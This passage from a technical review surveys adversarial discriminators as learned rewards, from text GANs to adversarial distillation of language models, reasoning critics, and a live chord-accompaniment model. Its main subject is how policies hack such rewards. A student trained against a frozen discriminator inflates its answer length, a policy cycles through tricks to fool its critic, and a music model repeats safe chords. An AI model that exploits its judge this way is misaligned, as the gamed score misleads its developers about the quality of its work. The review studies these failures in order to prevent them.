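The model with the best grade writes nearly the same sequence every time, so the grade alone can't show which model is better. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. One model is clearly better than another if its quality is higher at every level of variety. They built their own GAN from the best ideas in the literature and tried 300 settings for it, but only a sixth as many for the ordinary language model. The ordinary model still beat all the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of variety, on both the oracle task and news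 sentences.

On the news sentences, they measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in reference text. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which makes the same count against the model's other outputs, so a lower score means more variety. For sequences of up to five words, LeakGAN scored 0.27 on BLEU and 0.51 on Self-BLEU. The language model at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both, with 0.32 and 0.41.

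Caccia and colleagues also saw the generator's entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Earlier papers had often reported only quality, so some of the progress they claimed may have come from a loss of variety, which lowering the sampling temperature can produce without adversarial training. The poetry experts in the SeqGAN study judged poems individually, so their ratings couldn't reveal such a loss either.

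Two other studies from 2018 reached similar conclusions with different measures. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, ran 100 trials to find good settings for each model, then retrained the best version seven times because results depended heavily on chance. Human raters gave real sentences 4.27 out of 5, the simplest version of SeqGAN 3.49 and the ordinary language model 3.37. The difference between the two models was smaller than the variation between runs. But a new language model trained on SeqGAN's output predicted real text less well than one trained on the ordinary model's output, which suggests that SeqGAN had lost variety. By a text version of the Fréchet distance, the best results came from the lowest learning rate for the generator after pretraining, which Semeniuta and colleagues say amounts to no GAN training at all.

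They also found that BLEU can fail to penalize obvious nonsense. One GAN wrote fragments such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into", yet its BLEU score was 0.197, close to the language model's 0.204. The raters gave this GAN only 1.4 out of 5.

In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) measured how well GANs predict the next character of Wikipedia text. SeqGAN needed 1.85 bits per character after pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Adversarial training therefore made it a worse language model, lowering the probability it gave the correct character by about 9% on average. The test favours maximum likelihood, which directly optimises prediction. It also supplies the real preceding text, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped the model cope with its own mistakes.

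### Training without a head start

In Semeniuta and colleagues' comparison, every GAN with reasonable results had started from a pretrained generator, and the best ones tended to stay close to that starting point. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training could teach a model to write by itself. Their system, ScratchGAN, started from random weights, and three changes made the difference:

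- **A score for every word.** If the discriminator scores only whole sentences, the generator gets no useful signal early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises every sentence as fake. ScratchGAN's discriminator reads from left to right and scores the sentence after each word. The reward is 2D − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1.
- **Large batches.** Averaging over at least 512 sentences per update made the gradient less noisy. This brought the largest improvement.
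- **A restrained discriminator.** Standard techniques against overfitting kept the discriminator from memorising the training text and made its signal smoother.

With these changes, training was stable in all 50 runs with different random seeds. On news text, ScratchGAN reached a perplexity of 154, meaning that on average it was as uncertain about the next word as if choosing among 154 equally likely ones. Ordinary training reached 42, and random guessing 5,725. ScratchGAN did slightly better than the ordinary model on a Fréchet distance that compares the meaning of sentences, but its grammar was worse. It was the first word-level GAN to learn to write from a discriminator's scores alone, but it offered little practical advantage.

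De Masson d'Autume and colleagues report that several techniques that sound promising for a judge did not help. Using groups of discriminators, or training against past versions of the generator and discriminator, worked no better than using a single pair. A Wasserstein loss and five discriminator updates per generator update also failed. These results concern the generator's text, and nobody checked whether training on samples from past generators had made the discriminator harder to exploit.

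### A good detector can be a poor guide

Early text GANs produced poor text, so the discriminators in these experiments could often recognise it easily. But a discriminator can recognise machine text without giving the generator a useful signal for improving it. As with images and robots, the generator learns little if all its outputs score near zero or if the score depends on one telltale feature.

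The ScratchGAN experiments support this distinction. Discriminators that read each sentence in both directions had more information than those that read only left to right, but they tended to overfit and gave the generator less useful feedback. A discriminator could provide a good signal even when its probabilities were far from 1 for real text and 0 for generated text, as long as it scored the two differently.

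A discriminator can also miss a simple flaw. ScratchGAN's generator produced too few very short and very long sentences, which the discriminator should in theory have detected. The problem persisted until the researchers gave the discriminator each word's position as an extra input.

It is hard to tell from these studies how much the judge contributed to the failure. Caccia and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of optimising a generator through sampled words. They also tried using the discriminator to select sentences, which avoids that difficulty, but report only that this gave no additional insights. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) suspected instead that the discriminators' feedback had been unreliable, and tested this with better discriminators.

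### What pretrained models changed

By 2020, developers could start from models pretrained on large amounts of text. TextGAIL used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the generator and RoBERTa, with 125 million, as the discriminator. GPT-2's output was already fairly fluent, so it was closer to the reference text, and RoBERTa could evaluate more than surface features.

TextGAIL's discriminator compares two texts written for the same prompt x, one by a person (y⁺) and one by the generator (y⁻). If d is the score that it gives to a text, the generator's reward is

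σ(d(x, y⁻) − d(x, y⁺))

and the discriminator learns to make this number small. Its loss is the relativistic loss that R3GAN later used for images. Wu and colleagues argue that an ordinary discriminator can't properly reward a sentence that is better than the human one. A comparison helps only partly, since the training labels still always put the human text first.

They also replaced SeqGAN's simple updates with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Under PPO, the generator gains nothing more from making a well-rewarded text more likely once the text's probability has risen by a set fraction from its value before the update. This keeps a noisy reward from moving the generator too far at once. Finally, they gave human-written texts a fixed high reward and mixed them into the generator's training batches. These made up 30% of the texts at first and a smaller share later.

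On tasks with a prompt, people preferred TextGAIL's text to text from GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning. TextGAIL won 60% of comparisons and lost 35% when the task was to write a sentence that included three given words. For story endings, it won 61% and lost 23%. Without a prompt, there was no significant difference.

Removing one component at a time shows that a better judge was not enough. SeqGAN's method still diverged when both models were pretrained, and so did TextGAIL without PPO. Leaving out the human texts raised the perplexity from 15 to 133, while replacing RoBERTa with an untrained discriminator raised it only to 17 on the three-word task. So Caccia and colleagues were right that optimisation was a large part of the problem.

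Wu and colleagues also tested the discriminator, which hardly anyone else had done. They gave it stories with possible endings and had it pick the sensible one, a task it had not trained on. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 93% for a RoBERTa model trained on the task. A discriminator without pretraining got 51%, about the same as guessing.

TextGAIL's discriminator had therefore learned something about sensible stories that it could apply to texts its own generator had not written. But most of that ability depended on pretraining. The test did not include a discriminator trained once on GPT-2's outputs and then frozen, so it can't show whether alternating between training the generator and the discriminator added anything. The wrong endings also had not been optimised to fool the discriminator. Methods from 2025 and 2026 start from far stronger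 pretrained models, which makes the generator's task easier but leaves these questions about the judge open.

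## Discriminators that compare a language model with reference answers

Newer evidence on whether alternation helps a text discriminator comes from distillation, which means training a small "student" model to answer like a larger "teacher". Companies often sell access only to the text their strongest models produce, without the word probabilities. Developers then usually use sequence-level distillation, in which they collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student to reproduce them word by word. As in behavioural cloning, the student never trains on its own answers.

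*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The student is the generator, the teacher's answers are the reference data, and the discriminator's score is the whole reward, apart from a weak KL penalty.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Training goes like this:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. During the same pass, train the discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for the score.
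2. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt x, and let the discriminator score each one.
3. Make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The size of each push is the answer's "advantage", (d(x, yᵢ) − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation come from the eight scores. This is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.
4. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer and update the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, as in TextGAIL and R3GAN.
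5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more passes through the data.

The student's reward is the plain score, whereas TextGAIL's reward compares the answer with a reference. Comparing with the teacher's answer would make no difference here, because subtracting the group's mean would remove the teacher's score.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. To measure quality, GPT-4o rated each student answer and an answer of its own from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's share of the two ratings, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. On 500 held-out prompts the results were:

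| Student | Before | Sequence-level distillation | GAD | Length of GAD answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |
| Teacher | 51.7 | – | – | 329 (teacher's own) |

The differences are modest. If GPT-4o gave its own answer an 8, a score of 50.6 would mean a rating of about 8.2, and 52.1 a rating of about 8.7. GAD also did better on three sets of prompts from other sources, where sequence-level distillation improved the Qwen students little or not at all. In almost every comparison, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

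However, GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while those from sequence-level distillation stayed within about 3% of the teacher's length. Automatic judges often favour long answers, so length may explain some of GAD's lead.

Leaving out the discriminator's warm-up lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below sequence-level distillation. Chi and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in which the discriminator can't give informative feedback. Training the discriminator with an ordinary GAN loss lowered the 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. Using a discriminator about twice the student's size also lowered scores, to 47.8 for the 3B student and 50.5 for the 7B one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had suggested that the checking agent must be the more powerful one. These results don't support using a larger judge to get a better student, though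 a larger judge might still be harder to exploit.

### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues also compared training against a frozen discriminator with ordinary GAD, in which the discriminator keeps learning. The TextGAIL study lacked this comparison. For the frozen arm, they gave a student the usual one-pass warm-up, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it.

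After about 300 steps, the student trained against the frozen discriminator was hacking the reward. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. The GAD student showed no sign of this for the rest of training, which the paper puts at "thousands of training steps". (The two adversarial passes it describes come to roughly 1,600.)

The frozen discriminator probably failed partly because the student's answers grew longer and left the range on which the discriminator had been trained, much as Gao and colleagues described for reward models. Overshooting probably contributed too, because the KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, far below the 1 that even an error-free frozen discriminator needs. (The two weights aren't strictly comparable, since GRPO rescales the scores.) The experiment can't separate these causes, but continued updates address both. Too little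 training is an unlikely explanation, since the discriminator had two full passes and its negatives came from the same student that later trained against it.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a text discriminator has to keep learning, but it has limits. The sign of hacking was answer length, which is easy to see, and a subtler exploit could have gone unnoticed in either arm. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoint of each student to report by its GPT-4o score and required an acceptable answer length. The length requirement would hide a mild case of the same problem in GAD. Most importantly, they did not freeze GAD's final discriminator and train a student against it, as Farnia and Ozdaglar did with image GANs. The comparison therefore shows that updates protect the student while they continue, but it gives no reason to think that the final discriminator is any harder to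 exploit than the one that failed.

### Which answers to use as negatives

In GAD, every negative example comes from the current student. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) argue that only the student's update needs fresh answers. The discriminator can also learn from older ones, which keep it from forgetting the student's past mistakes.

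Their analysis starts from the discriminator's ideal score, which is again log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt. Here p is the teacher's distribution and q is that of the negatives, so the choice of negatives changes the reward. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. If all the negatives come from the current student, A scores 2.77 higher than B. If half of them instead come from recent versions of the student that gave each answer half the time, q becomes 35% A and 65% B, and the difference shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the scores depend less on the student's latest changes.

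With only two kinds of answer, GRPO would cancel even this change, because it divides by the spread of the scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that older negatives affect the student only when there are more than two kinds of answer and the gaps between their scores change by different proportions.

Old negatives also add bias, as any replay buffer does. Ma and colleagues prove that the mixture estimates the ideal reward more accurately as long as this bias adds less error than the reduction in noise removes. They assume this condition holds in practice and don't measure it.

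Their method keeps the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The batch size stays the same, so the discriminator does no extra work. They reran GAD with the same data and starting points, using three random seeds, and had three open models rate the answers. For the 7B Qwen student, the averages over four sets of prompts were:

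| Rating model | Sequence-level distillation | GAD | GAD with old negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

An 8B Llama student gained between 1.0 and 2.0 points over GAD. Old negatives helped in all 24 combinations of student, rating model and prompt set, but the combinations share prompts, so they aren't independent tests. The table also provides an outside check on GAD. GAD's lead over sequence-level distillation was close to zero under one of the three rating models, but it was clearer for the Llama student, at 1.1 to 2.4 points.

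Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's answer to a fresh student answer just before each update. In one run with each method, this accuracy fell below 50% six times under GAD, with a standard deviation of 0.087, and once with old negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.068. But each discriminator scored answers from a different student, so a steadier student could produce the same pattern. When both final discriminators scored the same answers, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.80. The two had therefore learned somewhat different rewards, but this doesn't show which was better.

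The pool also spans only about 16 steps of a 748-step training run, so it damps rapid swings but retains almost as little about exploits from early in training as GAD does.

### Distillation without a discriminator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, object that all this machinery is unnecessary. Their method collects one answer per prompt from the student before any training and never updates this set. After a warm-up on the teacher's answers, it trains the student by direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the teacher's answer y⁺ as the preferred one and the student's old answer y⁻ as the rejected one. The loss is

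−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

where π is the student and π₀ is the student after the warm-up. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but the "score" of an answer is now how much more likely training has made it. The student therefore needs no separate judge, and it writes no new answers during training.

With the same teacher and prompts, SODA equalled or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompt set, by 0.9 points on average. For the 7B student, SODA took about 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 40 hours for GAD, and used 36.6 GB of memory per GPU instead of 50.4 GB.

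The large difference in computing requirements follows from the design. The comparison of quality is less certain, because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning GAD. SODA chose the most likely word at each step when generating answers, while GAD sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.8, which can lower quality. SODA's warm-up also lasted up to three passes through the data, compared with one for GAD. The argument that SODA is more stable rests mainly on its design, which has no discriminator and so doesn't require keeping two models in balance.

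The student's score depended on where the rejected answers came from. On the chatbot prompts, the 3B Qwen student scored 49.2 with its own old answers, 48.0 with answers from a Llama model, and 47.7 with deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing its old answers with new ones also lowered the score, to 48.5 when the researchers collected them after 100 steps and 47.8 after 200 steps. They explain that the improved student's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the student learns less from the pairs.

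SODA works without fresh negatives, while GAD's judge failed without them, because the two methods use negatives for different purposes. GAD's student keeps writing new answers and moves towards whatever scores well, so it finds the places where an outdated judge is wrong. SODA's student trains on a fixed list of pairs, so it doesn't search for those errors. SODA's success suggests that a developer who only wants a good student may not need an adversarial judge. Because SODA doesn't produce a judge, its success doesn't show how to make one reliable.

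Ma and colleagues published their work five months later but did not include SODA in their comparison. The closest comparison is in an older paper on reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used DPO as a baseline for learning mathematics from expert answers, with new student answers as the rejected examples in each of three rounds. The 7B model answered 44.2% of test questions correctly before training, at most 36.9% after DPO, and 57.5% after adversarial training. This DPO differed from SODA in several ways, but the result suggests that the static approach may not carry over from chat to tasks where the model has to work out an answer.

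### A critic that reasons

The adversarial method in that comparison is RARO, short for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. Cai and colleagues designed it for tasks that have many good expert answers but no program that can check a new one. The policy reasons step by step before it answers. The discriminator, which they call a critic, sees the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, with the two answers in either order, but not the policy's reasoning. The critic also reasons in words, then picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie.

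Reinforcement learning trains both roles, with these rewards on the mathematics task:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that maximises its reward should therefore declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. When two answers are equally good, a tie gives the policy a steady 0.6, so the reward does not push it to change. If the critic had to guess instead, the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random.

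Several other measures keep training stable. A single model plays both roles, which saves memory. Half of the critic's examples come from a replay buffer that stores all the policy's past answers, whereas Ma and colleagues' pool keeps only the most recent ones. Training ignores outputs over a length limit and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), on the DeepMath collection of mathematics problems, and on writing poems. They compared it with supervised training on the expert answers and, where possible, with reinforcement learning from a program that checks answers:

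| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised | RARO | With a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Supervised training is a weak baseline here because it teaches the model to answer without reasoning first. A fairer baseline is reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable. With the 7B model, this method reached 49.3% on DeepMath, 8.2 points below RARO.

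The mathematics results also depend on unusually good labels. The expert answers in DeepMath are the correct final answers, so when the policy's answer differs in substance from the expert's, identifying the expert's answer is the same as identifying the correct one. RARO therefore had an answer key, even though it had no checking program. The poetry test is closer to the intended use because its expert poems came from a published collection, but its measurements are less certain because GPT-5 judged which of two poems was better.

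Removing parts of the method from the 1.5B DeepMath model, which scored 41.3% in full, showed what the critic needs:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% |
| Pairwise comparison | 36.9% |
| Tie option | 38.6% |
| Shared model | 39.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the order within the table isn't certain. The way training failed is more informative. Without reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time. Without the replay buffer, its rewards began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and it eventually declared only ties. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy was cycling through a set of tricks, returning to each once the critic could no longer detect it. Image GANs show the same cycling and forgetting, and in this language model, replaying old negatives clearly helped.

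Even with the full method, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of cases after about 150 steps. The model got only 41% of test questions right, so many of those ties probably went to wrong answers. On poems, the rewards of both the model and the critic kept oscillating, perhaps partly because a tie there earned the critic only 0.5, no more than a blind guess. Cai and colleagues also report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, so a developer who freezes it would get a judge whose preferences depend on when training stopped.

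RARO's steps took 15% to 32% longer than those of training with a checking program, and it needed more of them.

### When the discriminator learns style

A discriminator that labels every teacher answer good and every student answer bad can succeed by recognising the teacher's style. Chi and colleagues describe GAD's student as picking up the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". In Ma and colleagues' GAD run, the discriminator preferred the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. Yet in the original study, GPT-4o rated GAD's 7B student and its teacher almost equally, at 50.8 and 51.7. The discriminator may have detected errors that GPT-4o missed, but its accuracy could equally come from phrasing, layout and length, all of which a student can change without improving the substance of its answers.

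Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels so that a discriminator can't get them right just by recognising who wrote the text. Their method, R-AIRL, labels the student's written reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's, and as bad if it doesn't. It also adds damaged copies of the expert's reasoning to the bad examples. Both classes therefore contain text in the student's style and in the expert's.

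The reward is the discriminator's logit, and it can apply to every token, every 15th token, or only the last. Rewarding only the last token usually worked best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7B Qwen model reached 70.1% with supervised training, 85.8% with a reward on the last token only, and 38.4% with a reward on every token. The researchers attribute the low result to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. With the best setting for each case, R-AIRL beat supervised training in 7 of 9 combinations of model and task.

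In some runs, the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, while the share of correct answers did not improve. Mixing the styles therefore reduces one kind of shortcut but doesn't rule out others.

Agreement with the expert works as a label only when two answers are easy to compare, which rules out poems and open-ended conversations. When the expert is right, checking for agreement amounts to checking whether the answer is correct, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as verifier-free. The label can also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

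### Using the judge after training

R-AIRL and RARO both reuse the judge to select among finished answers, which gives some evidence of how reliable the judge is when frozen. Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest learned reward. This beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the failed model with a score for every token, but this only raised it from 38.4% to 55.7%. With a score at the end instead, the same model gained 3.0 points, from 85.8% to 88.8%.

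In the most interesting test, reward models selected among answers from a model they had not trained with. The reward models were built on Llama and on Qwen3 and trained on each of the three tasks, and the answers came from a Qwen2.5 model that had learned by supervised training alone. All 18 combinations beat random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 points, so the learned reward transfers to a different generator and even to a different task. As with the filtering of GAN images, though, the model that produced the answers had never been trained to maximize these reward models' scores.

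The reward could also help locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues altered one number or operation in a correct solution and looked for the steepest drop between neighbouring tokens' scores. With a score for every token, the drop fell within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, which was 24 to 48 percentage points better than chance. Inserted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, especially for a judge trained partly on damaged solutions.

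RARO's critic can pick an answer by knockout tournament, comparing two of the policy's answers at a time and advancing the better one. With 16 answers per question, this raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%, but the share of the policy's poems preferred to the expert's stayed at 25.0%. The critic had trained only on pairs containing one expert answer, so its success in mathematics shows that it learned something about correctness that also applies to other pairs. In poetry it may have learned mostly how to tell the policy's poems from the expert's, which helps little in choosing between two of the policy's poems.

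### When the reference answer is not better

GAD and SODA assume that the teacher's answer is better than the student's. The scores cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' description of the untrained student's answers as "almost strictly inferior". On one set of prompts, GPT-4o gave the untrained 7B Qwen model an average of 49.1 and the teacher 49.9. The averages are so close that the student's answer was probably as good or better on many prompts, and those pairs had the wrong label. Chen and colleagues accept that the assumption will fail for larger students, such as one with 72 billion parameters.

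Wrong labels do less harm while the student has a lot to learn, because they partly cancel out. As the student approaches the teacher, the scores become mostly noise, and GAD's version of GRPO magnifies that noise by dividing the scores by their standard deviation. RARO avoids this by allowing ties and leaving out the division.

A different problem arises when the student becomes better than the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives an excellent answer 10% of the time and an adequate one 90%, while the student has reached 30% and 70%. An excellent answer is then more likely to have come from the student, so even the best possible discriminator scores it at log(0.1/0.3), or −1.10, and scores an adequate one at log(0.9/0.7), or 0.25. Training on these scores makes the student's excellent answers rarer until it is only as good as the teacher.

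A tie option doesn't solve this, because RARO's critic still gets the most reward for identifying the expert, and an answer that is too good can reveal that the policy wrote it, as a bad one can. If GPT-5's verdicts on the poems are right, the trained policy wrote the better poem in a quarter of the pairs, and in each of those the critic's reward favoured the worse one. R-AIRL has a similar limit, because it counts a correct answer as bad whenever the expert was wrong.

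GAD's 14B student scored slightly higher than its teacher, 52.1 against 51.7. This doesn't refute the argument, because the student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's and the researchers had picked the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score. A student can also beat its teacher's average without writing a better answer than the teacher's best, by concentrating on the kinds of answer that the teacher usually gets right. To reward anything beyond that, the training signal needs information about quality that the reference answers don't contain.

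## Adding a realism score to a task reward that is being exploited

A separate task reward can supply information about quality that the reference data lack. It might score whether an answer is correct, or how well it fits the question. A policy can exploit this reward too, so some developers add the score of a discriminator that they keep training on the policy's latest outputs. The policy then maximises

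R(y) + w · (realism score of y)

where R is the task reward and w is the weight on realism. The discriminator penalises outputs that do well on the task but look unlike real ones, and the task reward penalises outputs that look real but do the task badly.

### What the combination can prevent

Suppose the realism score is the discriminator's logit and the discriminator is always optimal. The logit's average over the policy's outputs is −KL(q‖p), so the policy maximises E_q[R] − w · KL(q‖p). This is the RLHF objective with the reference data in place of the starting model, and it has the same kind of solution:

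q*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(R(y)/w)

An exploit that never occurs in the reference data has p = 0, so it disappears however much the task reward overrates it. An exploit that does occur there becomes more common. For example, suppose a task reward for music gives a repetitive loop of chords 1 point more than a varied accompaniment that is just as good:

| Loops in real music | Loops in the policy's music, w = 1 | Loops in the policy's music, w = 0.25 |
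|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 93% |

The discriminator limits how often the policy uses a realistic exploit but doesn't eliminate it.

The reward formula also affects how well a realism score can deter exploits. With GAIL's −log(1 − D) and an optimal discriminator, the average realism score ranges from 0, when no output looks real, to log 2 (about 0.69), when the policy matches the data. If the realism score has weight w and an unrealistic exploit earns over 0.69w more task reward than realistic outputs do, the policy gets a higher total reward from the exploit, even with a realism score of 0.

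### A model that repeats safe chords

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) applies this arrangement to a model that accompanies a live melody with chords. The model must choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany. It first trains on real songs by maximum likelihood, then trains with reinforcement learning to recover from mistakes and sudden changes.

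The task reward measures coherence, meaning how well the chords fit the melody. It averages the scores of eight frozen judges, some of which learned to tell real pairs of melody and chords from random pairings. Fixed rules also penalise invalid sequences, long silences, stopping early, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The policy still learned to repeat a few safe chords that scored well, which the last rule allows if the policy switches between them. A musician who tried ReaLchords, an earlier system trained on such rewards, complained that it kept playing "the same two chords".

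Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those from real songs. It gives each whole sequence a reward of −log(1 − D), with the same weight as the coherence score and the rule penalties.

This reward can encourage variety even when every sequence looks real. If the policy uses only half of the progressions found in real songs, each is twice as common in its output as in those songs. The best discriminator then gives them D = 1/3, and the reward falls from 0.69 to 0.41. If the policy uses only a tenth of the progressions, the reward falls to 0.10.

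### Updating the discriminator only when it falls behind

As with other GANs, a discriminator that gets too far ahead leaves the policy with little useful signal. GAPT therefore trains it in two phases:

1. During the first 200 policy updates, update the discriminator once after every five policy updates.
2. After that, average the adversarial reward over the last three policy updates. Update the discriminator only if this average exceeds 1.0, and otherwise leave it frozen.

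A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D ≈ 0.63. Against an optimal discriminator the average can't exceed 0.69, apart from sampling noise, so an average above 1.0 means that the discriminator has fallen behind. The rule accepts a somewhat outdated judge in return for a reward that changes less often. (Developers can use the same rule for a detector trained on known exploits.)

In the run that Wu and colleagues describe, the discriminator had 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates. Each discriminator update consisted of eight gradient steps. That was enough training to guide this policy, but it gives little reason to expect that the discriminator would withstand a new policy, and they didn't freeze the final discriminator to test this.

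### Results in simulation

The researchers played held-out melodies to each model. They measured harmony as the share of time steps at which the melody note belonged to the current chord, and diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns in a set. They also tested the models on songs from a collection that none of them had trained on:

| Model | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
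|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real accompaniments | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Over three training runs on the first set of songs, diversity averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. The harmony gain of 0.02 is less certain because harmony varied by 0.017 between GAPT's runs. The diversity measure isn't fully independent of the coherence judges, since it uses part of one to compare chord sequences.

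Adding the discriminator also helped when a version of GRPO replaced PPO, raising diversity from 16.9 to 26.6 and harmony from 0.459 to 0.478.

The balance between the rewards mattered more. Doubling the weight on the adversarial reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing diversity. Doubling the coherence weight changed little.

In a test without the rules, the policy produced invalid chord sequences that exploited both remaining rewards. Real songs contain no such sequences, so an optimal discriminator would have scored them zero. Either the actual discriminator scored them too high or the coherence reward outweighed its penalty. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does show that outputs can exploit both rewards without resembling real data. Restoring only the rule against invalid sequences brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1.

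### Playing with musicians

Wu and colleagues then asked 12 experienced musicians to play with three anonymised systems: GAPT, ReaLchords and the model trained only by maximum likelihood. With each system, the musicians played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated how well the chords matched, how quickly the system adapted, and how much control they felt they had.

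GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control but not for how well the chords matched. In the recorded sessions, the two systems had almost the same harmony, 0.467 and 0.462, but GAPT's diversity was higher, at 11.8 compared with 9.8.

The musicians never played with a version of GAPT that lacked the discriminator, so their ratings can't isolate the discriminator's effect. GAPT also trained on three collections of songs, while ReaLchords trained on one, and only GAPT's training included a bonus for varied choices. But in simulation, GAPT without the discriminator scored about the same on diversity as ReaLchords, so these other differences hardly changed diversity. The discriminator is therefore a plausible explanation for the musicians' preference.

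### A discriminator that can't see the melody

GAPT's discriminator receives only the chords, so it can learn what real accompaniments are like in general but can't detect whether the chords fit the melody. It rates a common progression as realistic even under the wrong melody, much as Valvano and colleagues' discriminator did with realistic heart outlines that didn't fit the scan. Only the coherence reward can penalise such a mismatch, so if that reward is too high for mismatched chords, the policy can exploit the error.

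When Wu and colleagues showed the discriminator the melody as well, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.467 and diversity from 26.6 to 23.5. They suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melodies and chords from the training songs. Hiding the melody prevents this and helps the score carry over to new melodies.

### Adversarial rewards for images

*AdaNAT* (2024) and *AdaGen* (2026) use similar rewards for image generators. Both train an adversarial reward model together with a policy, partly because measures such as FID evaluate large sets of images and can't easily score a single one.

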